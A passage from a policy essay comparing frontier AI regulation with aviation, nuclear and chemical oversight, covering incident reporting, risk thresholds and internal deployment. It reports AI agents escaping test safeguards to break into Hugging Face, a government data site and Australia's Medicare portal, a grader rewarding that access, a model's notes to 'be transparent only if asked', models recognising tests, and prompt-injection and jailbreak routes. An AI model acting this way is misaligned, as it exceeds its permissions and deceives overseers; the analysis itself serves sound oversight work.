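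Hiring is difficult because the companies compete for the same people. The maximum salary on the general US federal pay scale was about $195,000 in 2025, while leading developers often advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. The British institute has offered up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service, and recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Such hires are probably unavoidable, since few people outside the companies have built frontier models, but they make it more important to have waiting periods for staff who want to return to the companies.

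Money need not be the obstacle. Assigning a supervisory team as large as the Federal Reserve's to each of a dozen developers would take 180 to 240 specialists. At $400,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $72–96 million, or $6–8 million per developer. That is under 2% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. A fee set by law would be safer than one the regulator had to negotiate with each company.

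Getting access to models is a harder problem. The British institute said in late 2025 that it had tested more than 30 models, but developers decide what it sees and for how long, and a company that dislikes its questions can cooperate less. The EU's legal powers mainly cover models on its market, and none of the three bodies has a clear right to examine a model that a company uses only internally. Without that right, a regulator depends on the developer to mention whatever most needs examining, as the FAA did when it let Boeing describe MCAS.

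All three bodies also belong to departments that promote the AI industry, much as Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Commerce Department made its promotional role explicit in June 2025, when it renamed the American centre and said the centre would guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, as well as test models.

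### Political pressure on releases

The American centre is at risk from political interference as well as capture by industry. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 in June 2026 drew the charge that politics could decide which models reach the public. A few months earlier, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company in such a dispute has reason to suspect retaliation when another department shuts its product down.

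The suspicion is understandable but unproven. Researchers had found a real way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the standard and test results are unpublished. The centre's experts may have given sound technical advice, but they were later asked to report informally to a White House office, which makes it harder to tell their judgement from the president's.

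A regulator could answer doubts about its competence and independence by publishing its test criteria in advance and its reasons after each decision, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If its leaders overruled its specialists, it should disclose that too. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the House inquiry had to obtain internal records to discover that FAA managers had overruled their engineers.

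## Do incident reports lead to better rules?

FAA officials learned how much power Boeing had given MCAS only after the first 737 MAX crash. A regulator that depends on companies for information needs to hear about faults earlier. *Near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are a good source. They are much more common than accidents, and the people involved survive to explain them. But the explanations help only if they reach someone who can change a rule, a design or a procedure.

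### How aviation turns a failure into a rule

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

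The FAA afterwards required pilots to keep their last assigned altitude until they reach a published part of the approach. It also began collecting reports of near misses, but pilots did not want to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

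A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone for details, and they remove anything that identifies the reporter before sharing the account. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, as long as they wrote to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. People who have just made a mistake therefore have a selfish reason to report it, and the FAA gives up few penalties in return, because it would seldom have heard about the mistake otherwise.

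People report only what they notice, so airlines also study data from the recorders on ordinary flights and can find, for example, that crews keep approaching one runway too fast. Usually only one person, often from the pilots' union, can link the data to a particular crew, because otherwise pilots would see the recorder as a tool for disciplining them. Pilots can also report to their own airline, where a committee from the company, the union and the FAA decides what to do. Since 2007 a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) has pooled much of this material, so that a warning at one airline can reach the others.

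The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress took it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the department includes the FAA, which investigators may have to blame. Manufacturers, airlines and the FAA supply experts to help establish the facts, but the Board's own staff write the analysis. Courts cannot admit the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so witnesses have less reason to treat an interview as the start of a lawsuit.

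The Board issues recommendations but cannot punish anyone or write rules. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days. Because the Board doesn't make the rules, it can ask for whatever would have prevented the accident, while the FAA has to weigh the cost and take responsibility for the decision. The FAA can refuse a recommendation. If it agrees and the fault lies in a type of aircraft, it can issue a binding airworthiness directive. Changing a general operating rule usually takes longer, because the agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and estimate the costs.

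### Nuclear plants and chemical sites

American nuclear plants report to the NRC, which can also fine them. They must phone in the most urgent events within one to eight hours and send written reports on a longer list of events within 60 days. The NRC publishes the written reports. Immunity matters less here than it does for pilots, because a plant's resident inspectors would probably notice a serious event. But a legal duty to report mostly produces reports of the events the law lists. INPO, the industry's own body, confidentially collects and shares a wider range of experience. It took on this job after the accident at Three Mile Island, because nobody there had received the warning from Davis-Besse.

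Through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, the NRC also estimates how close an event came to disaster by calculating how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already failed. An event counts as a *precursor* if that probability was at least one in a million. For the hole that acid ate in the Davis-Besse reactor lid, the estimate was about 6 in 1,000, or about 6,000 times the threshold.

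In 1990 Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate chemical accidents. It gave the Board no power to fine or regulate and kept its conclusions out of suits for damages. The EPA and OSHA must answer the Board's recommendations within 180 days but need not accept them. In 2006 the Board counted 281 combustible dust fires and explosions since 1980 that had killed 119 people, and asked OSHA for a general standard. Two years later sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA began work on a rule in 2009 but dropped it in 2017, and it still has no general standard for combustible dust.

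The Board also hears about few incidents that cause no harm. The 1990 law required it to make companies report accidental releases, but the Board didn't issue that rule until 2020, after a federal court ordered it to. Companies must now tell the Board within eight hours about a release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage, but they don't have to report near misses.

The Board costs about $14 million a year. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Trump administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA. Congress still funded it for fiscal 2026, in a law signed in January 2026, but it needs a new appropriation every year. The duplication argument is weak because the Board often has to judge the two agencies' rules and inspections, as it did after Texas City, and neither agency could credibly do that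 for itself.

### Do more reports mean more danger?

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, so it can rise even as an activity becomes safer. Suppose an airline has 100 near misses a year and its staff report 10% of them, which makes 10 reports. The airline then promises not to punish anyone. Near misses fall by 40% to 60, staff report half of them, and the number of reports triples to 30.

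In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the people who sent them. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year under the new law they filed more than 900. Most of that increase probably came from greater willingness to report rather than more dangerous flying. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found a similar effect in hospitals, where nursing units with better leadership and teamwork recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them.

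A low number of reports can be just as misleading. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) searched the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals known for their work on safety. Their search and the hospitals' existing methods together found 393 cases of harm from treatment, but voluntary reports covered only four of them.

It is harder to show that reporting prevents accidents, because nobody can observe how American aviation would have fared without ASRS. The best evidence is Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). It found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after near misses without a clear warning sign. So reporting probably helps, but mostly when people already recognise the event as dangerous. Space shuttle flights,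 for example, continued even though engineers had many reports of burned O-rings.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter hit a regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. Its crew had told the controller they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, a practice called *visual separation*.

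In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the full analysis from the agency's final report. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) is a presentation by the investigator in charge of the safety data. Together, they give an unusually complete picture of what was on record before the crash.

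| Record | What it contained | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | The airlines, and the FAA in part |
| Cockpit collision alarms picked up on the ground | About 15 a month | The ASIAS programme, which did not actively monitor them |
| FAA risk-detection system | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | The FAA's air traffic organisation |
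| FAA radar archive | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | The FAA, which had not used it to count them |
| Army safety system | No near misses | The Army |

The figure of 390 a month adds up to the 15,214 close encounters that FlightGlobal reported soon after the crash. It is the least alarming number in the table, because visual separation allowed aircraft to pass that close and most of the encounters probably broke no rule. The radar archive is more worrying, because it shows that helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an airliner about 480 times between 2018 and early 2025, or 5.6 times a month. Almost half of the helicopters on Route 4 went above its altitude limit at least once.

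No one outside the FAA could combine these records. The airline, PSA, reviewed its own pilots' reports and some alarm data, often months late, but could not see the radar-based counts. The Army did not participate in ASIAS. When a helicopter without the alarm equipment sets off an airliner's alarm, the helicopter's crew may never know. The information could have made a difference, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned its aircraft had been involved in such events.

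The FAA's air traffic organisation missed the danger even though it had most of the data. Its detection system generated 874 preliminary reports on the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a regulation, and they classified none of the reports as a near midair collision. The FAA had no agreed definition of "too close", and where the rules permitted close passes, compliance was a poor guide to risk. The investigators cited both Vaughan and Rasmussen to explain how controllers and helicopter crews had come to accept a practice that had worked so many times.

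Some controllers did recognise the danger. In May 2013 a jet broke off its landing to avoid a helicopter at the same spot, in what The Air Current calls a nearly identical scenario. Controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members did not recall senior managers explaining why nothing happened. The group then asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because its specification reserved "hotspots" for places where aircraft move on the ground.

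The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so the people deciding whether the route was safe worked for the agency that had designed it. The FAA requires airlines to warn outsiders who could reduce a hazard, but its guidance for its own air traffic organisation did not require this. Staff could report confidentially, but some feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

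Even a formal recommendation had not persuaded the FAA to require cockpit displays of nearby traffic. The NTSB asked for such a requirement for tour flights in busy areas after two sightseeing aircraft collided in Alaska in 2019. In November 2024 the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements. The NTSB found in a simulation that equipment of this kind would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision near Washington, compared with about 20 seconds for the alarm they had.

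The rules changed within about a year of the deaths. The FAA closed the dangerous part of Route 4 and issued an interim rule in January 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The NTSB named the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to act on recommendations among the causes. Its 50 recommendations include an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. Pilots and radar had supplied enough warnings before the crash, but nobody outside the FAA had both the data and the power to demand an answer.

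### What OpenAI has disclosed

AI companies have begun to report their own near misses publicly, though usually under pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an almost abandoned German wiki. OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the incident and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

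OpenAI published the framework later that month with six cases. The framework is voluntary, as *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out, so the company can still withhold a case. By 16 October the total was 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

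In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Whether this was ethical came up several times in the agent's written reasoning before it went ahead. A separate AI model graded the task and marked some of the resulting answers correct. Developers use such grades in training, so training can reward unauthorized access that the grader overlooks.

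OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring. The incidents therefore led to better rules, but only inside one company, just as United warned only its own pilots in 1974. Readers also cannot tell from the 19 cases whether OpenAI's agents behave worse than other companies', because a developer that has published fewer cases may have safer agents, weaker monitoring or less candour.

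### The Medicare portal

Australia's government learned of a breach by an OpenAI agent nearly three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the internal agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.

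On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by day 54, 29 days before the email. Better monitoring could lead to earlier recording, but only a decision to tell the victim sooner could shorten the remaining 29 days, and no Australian law specific to AI set a deadline for doing so. The government now plans to introduce a deadline, a regulator and what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties". White's *Australia rolls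 out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and accept outside evaluation of their models. Legislation is due in 2027.

### Who must report, and to whom?

California already requires frontier AI developers to report incidents, New York will from January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for developers that sign it.

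| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, or deception that gets round the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk | Almost the same definition | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches |
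| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who may see it | Officials; the public gets anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Officials, in confidence | Officials, under confidentiality rules |

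The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered California's reporting duty. It injured nobody, and on the published facts the agent did not deceive anyone at OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The definition, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers accidents and the most frightening near misses but leaves out ordinary near misses, which aviation learns from with the least harm. The European code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days. It is less clear whether the code covers an unreleased model that attacks a computer in Australia.

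If California's deadline had applied, it would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But all three deadlines run from the time the developer finds out about the incident, so a company that searches its logs carefully has to report sooner than one that doesn't, and a company that never looks has nothing to report. Rules that require companies to report incidents therefore also need to require them to monitor for incidents.

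Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report but can leave one government unaware of what another knows. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending New York's reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would be quick to arrange, but it would not inform foreign governments or a company that had been hacked. The helicopter operators near Washington were also not informed, and the NTSB asked that they be notified directly.

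*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, counts how California sorts incoming incident reports among the early choices that will shape its system for years. An official could easily give a fabricated citation and an escaped AI agent the same attention without something like the NRC's precursor estimates, which measure how close a reactor incident came to catastrophe. Such estimates are much harder to make for AI because there is no agreed model of the steps between an incident and a catastrophe.

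### What AI still lacks

AI incident reports can draw on better records than aviation reports could in 1974. Developers can record nearly everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, and OpenAI used such records to find the Medicare breach weeks later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep these records and give them to investigators on request. However, written reasoning may conceal an agent's actions as well as explain them. During training, one OpenAI model left notes telling later runs to "be transparent only if asked".

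AI has no equivalent of NASA's role in aviation, a neutral body that collects near misses and ordinary mistakes from every company and shares the lessons with all of them. An engineer at an AI company can use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, or go to the authorities as a whistleblower. Public databases only partly fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that relies on news coverage, as in its entry *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026), so it misses incidents that journalists never hear about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from other industries and discusses how compulsory and voluntary reporting can work together.

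Companies also have little protection when they report their own incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026, and both then faced demands from American and European authorities. Those authorities have good reason to ask, but their demands may discourage other companies from disclosing. Aviation partly solves this problem for companies as well as pilots. If an airline promptly reports its own violation and fixes the cause, the FAA normally closes the case without a fine. An AI regulator could offer the same for near misses while still punishing concealment and repeated failures. The offer would need narrow limits because a company can profit from taking a shortcut, unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude.

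The largest gap is the lack of an independent investigator. OpenAI investigated its own agents, judged how serious each case was and chose what to publish. The researchers who exposed the wiki incident could rebuild the deleted posts only because the site kept its edit history, and most of what agents do leaves no public trace. An AI investigation board would need a legal right of access to logs, models and staff. It would also need engineers who can interpret the logs and models, a separate budget that the agencies it criticises do not control, and a regulator that can act on its recommendations. The NTSB can send a recommendation to an agency with the power to bind every airline, but no American agency has a clear power to order every AI developer to fix the same fault.

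## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Governments could copy many safeguards from older industries, such as independent accident investigators, but these will work only if AI shares the conditions that made them effective. For example, resident inspectors need a site to inspect, and a regulator can't enforce an order to ground an aircraft without finding its owners. Seven features of frontier AI largely determine which safeguards carry over.

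| Frontier AI | Carries over | Needs changing | Fails for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers often cannot explain a failure | Independent investigation | Safety cases | Proof that a model meets a numerical limit |
| The design keeps changing | Review of each change | Certificates, which need short lives | One approval for a finished design |
| Products change faster than laws | A duty to manage one's own hazards | Technical standards, which an agency must revise often | Detailed technical rules in a statute |
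| Harm can happen before release | Permits for experiments | Inspections, which must cover internal use | Checks only at the point of sale |
| People misuse the product on purpose | Security plans | Testing, which needs people who attack the model | Failure rates from random tests |
| About a dozen companies lead | Continuous supervision | Peer review, because the peers are rivals | Accident statistics as a guide to whom to inspect |
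| Harm is hard to trace | Recorders, in the form of logs | Liability law | Lawsuits as the main safeguard |

### Failures that nobody can explain

Engineers can usually find out why an aircraft part broke, but AI developers often can't find out why a model failed. Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers frequently cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. Developers train a model towards something they can measure, such as predicting the next word, which captures only part of what they want. They then add protections that may not hold in unfamiliar conditions. Users have got past some of these protections just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

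An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA agree in advance on what will count as proof that an aircraft meets each rule. An AI developer and its regulator could not yet do the same for a rule that a model must never help anyone make a weapon, because no known test or calculation would prove that a model meets it.

Governments have regulated poorly understood machines before. In 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, the US Congress required steamboat inspections. Inspectors had to check that boilers were safe, but the law did not define "safe", and explosions continued. A second law in 1852 added a pressure test for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Enforcement stayed local and patchy, and in 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.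 AI regulation in 2026 is closer to the 1838 law than to modern aircraft certification. The steamboat laws suggest that a government can usefully start regulating before the science is ready, but that a vague duty achieves little until it comes with specific tests and qualified inspectors.

### Designs that keep changing

An aircraft's type certificate covers one fixed design, but within a few weeks an AI developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power for each answer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to report.

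Suppose a company must report any change that improves a model's score on some dangerous task by 5% or more. Its engineers make 30 changes that each improve the score by 1%. Together, these raise the score by 35% (1.01³⁰ ≈ 1.35), but no single change is large enough to report. The chemical industry's rule that companies must review every change would still help, as long as they compared each new version with the last one that outsiders had assessed, rather than with the version just before it. At present, companies mostly decide for themselves which changes matter. Under California's SB 53, they describe their own criteria, and the European code relies on a developer's judgement that a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety.

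Legislation is slower still. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. These thresholds don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers, which developers can now also increase to improve performance. It makes sense for a statute to contain the duties, penalties and power to inspect, and for an agency to keep the list of tests and thresholds, which it can revise.

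### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation and nuclear regulators both use numerical limits on risk, and many proposals for AI would copy them. Engineers derived aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from the accident record of earlier aircraft. They had seen roughly one serious accident in every million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of those accidents. They therefore set one in 10 million as the target for all systems together. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and shared the target equally among them:

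1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The official guidance admits that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

The NRC's usual benchmark for reactors is core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. International advisers recommend once in 100,000 years for new plants. The NRC's benchmark goes back to its 1986 policy that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' other risks of dying in an accident or from cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the plant could add at most 5 in 10 million. The limit on core damage is a simpler way to check that a plant meets this goal, since a damaged core doesn't always release much radiation.

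Both limits began with a judgement about how much risk the public would tolerate. A company then has to show through engineering analysis that its design stays within the limit. For a reactor, analysts list the ways an accident could develop and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. Core damage would occur by this path 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years. The analysts add up the frequencies for all the paths they have found and compare the total with the benchmark.

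Operating experience provides a rough check on the calculations. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered serious core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the NRC's benchmark. Many of the reactors were older designs, so new ones may do better, but the calculations evidently missed some paths to core damage.

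### Three billion hours

Nobody can confirm aviation's figure of one failure in a billion flight hours by flying the aircraft. If the true chance of failure in each trial is 1/*N*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3*N* trials, so a tester needs about that many trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the real rate is below 1/*N*. For a rate of one in a billion, that means about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

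Manufacturers avoid the problem by testing components and using backups. Showing that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 copies of the part can complete in about four months. If an aircraft has two such parts and needs only one of them, the chance that both fail in the same hour is (1/100,000)², or one in 10 billion. This works only if the parts fail independently.

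The same method at first gives a less discouraging answer for AI. To show that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, causes serious harm less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs to run it on 3 million tasks without a failure. If each task takes ten minutes, that is 500,000 hours of work, but 1,000 copies of the agent could finish it in about three weeks. No aircraft manufacturer can copy its product so cheaply. If one failure turned up, the developer could in principle still reach the same confidence with about 4.7 million tasks in total.

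Someone must also check the results. Checking 3 million tasks at five minutes each would take people 250,000 hours, or roughly 140 working years. A developer would use another model to do this, but if that model can't detect a certain kind of failure, it won't find any, however many tasks it checks.

Backups are also less useful for AI. If two models check an agent's work and each misses one dangerous action in 1,000, together they should miss only one in a million, provided their mistakes are independent. If they make the same mistakes, they will still miss one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues report signs that separately developed models process information in similar ways, so buying the second checker from another company may not make the two independent.

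### Why representative tasks are hard to find

The calculation is valid only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the work the agent will do. Flight hours are much alike, and engineers know the range of temperatures and winds an airliner will meet. But people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose agent, in settings its developer has never seen.

Suppose one real task in 1,000 involves a web page with hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent, and the agent does something harmful in 1% of those cases. Its overall failure rate is at least 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit. If the developer's test tasks included no such pages, the agent could complete 3 million of them without a failure, and the developer could conclude that it was safe.

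Standard tests have already missed failures that appeared in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. Unlike aircraft wings, models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

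*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends concentrating tests on the conditions most likely to reveal serious problems, because random tests may rarely include them, and then monitoring the system in use. This is a good way to find faults, but testers cannot work out the overall failure rate from the results unless they know how often those conditions occur in practice.

Developers can at least measure how consistently an agent behaves. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, using 12 measures adapted from safety engineering. For one measure, they ran each task several times and calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the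 time. Over 24 months of releases, the models' accuracy improved a good deal, but their reliability improved only slightly.

Newer models may do better, so the result could already be out of date, but the method should last longer. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. For the same reason, one failure in a million tasks may be too many. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day, which is tolerable if it misfiles documents but not if it deletes hospital records.

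### What AI frameworks use instead of numbers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power use such limits routinely. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must then show that their products meet the standard. AI companies mostly set their own standards, and define them loosely.

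Under many frameworks, developers assess how much danger a new model adds to what existing models already make possible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each new model raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by 20% over the one before, and developers accept each increase, the risk after five models is 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5 times what it was. NASA accepted damage to the shuttle's O-rings in much the same way. Developers would prevent this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what an attacker could do without AI.

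Requiring developers to put a number on their models' risk today could make things worse, since officials might trust the number more than they should. But a government could decide how much harm it will accept before anyone can prove that a model meets the limit, because that decision is more about values than engineering. Companies and evaluators would then have a common target and could see how far their evidence falls short.

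### Products that can do harm before anyone buys them

A check at the point of sale suits a product that can hurt people only after it is sold. But AI developers use new models inside their own companies first, often with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer would get. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. An internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, and Kwon and Casper point out that some companies give researchers versions that comply with any request.

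Other industries offer precedents for regulating a product at this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on AI used inside companies, examines three from American law.

*Dangerous pathogens.* A laboratory needs a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services to possess the Ebola virus for any purpose. The laboratory has to submit plans for security, safe handling and responding to an accident, and the Attorney General's office checks the applicants.

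A company can study small quantities of a new chemical without the EPA's permission, but it must assess the health risks and warn everyone who might be exposed, including its own staff. Before supplying the chemical to a few customers as a trial, it must show the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people it will supply or expose.

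A manufacturer needs an experimental use permit from the EPA before testing an unregistered pesticide. It must submit the results of earlier toxicity tests, and the EPA can refuse the permit.

In all three cases, the law covers the experiment as well as the eventual product, and the rules for chemicals become stricter as more people are exposed. Similarly, an AI permit could limit how many copies of a new model a company may run, which systems they can reach and which staff may use them, then relax those limits as evidence accumulates. This would be harder for AI because a developer may not know what a new model can do until it has tested the model, whereas a laboratory knows whether it has Ebola. Some limits would therefore have to apply to every new frontier model by default.

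Stix and colleagues, mostly from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, nevertheless address their recommendations to companies. They suggest that an internal team evaluate each model before staff use it, and that an oversight board, preferably made up of outsiders, decide whether to allow that use. They do not rule out government action later, but their own examples support it sooner, since oversight in the other industries usually meant a permit that an official could refuse.

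### What the law says about internal use

Existing AI laws partly cover how companies use their own models internally. Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress. Both state laws require large developers to send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers must also review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Officials have no independent way to check the summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test results.

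The bill in Congress would ban unapproved deployment only when a developer made a model available to others, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without triggering the ban. The bill would also let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed.

Registration helps with that last problem, although a register of companies does not show which models they are running. New York makes large developers identify themselves to the state, and Illinois requires similar disclosures, along with named contacts and payments towards the cost of regulation, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

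The EU's AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper read this as including most internal use, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open and sets out arguments on both sides. Even if the Act does cover most internal use, a developer must submit the detailed risk reports only when it puts a model on the market. For an internal model, European officials would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

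SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would go much further. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research and would limit the share of their computing power they devote to it. These limits resemble the EPA's cap on the quantity of an experimental chemical. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly. That worry is still reasonable because AI research is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

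### People who look for the failures

Aircraft designers assume that pilots want to land safely, but some users of an AI model will keep trying to make it fail until they succeed.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when someone is deliberately looking for failures. Suppose only one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. An ordinary user will probably never find one, but an attacker who automatically sends 3 million varied requests has a 95% chance of doing so. An attacker can therefore find a weakness fairly cheaply, even though the same arithmetic makes safety so expensive to prove. The attacker can then reuse the successful request or publish it, and it may get past the safeguards nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

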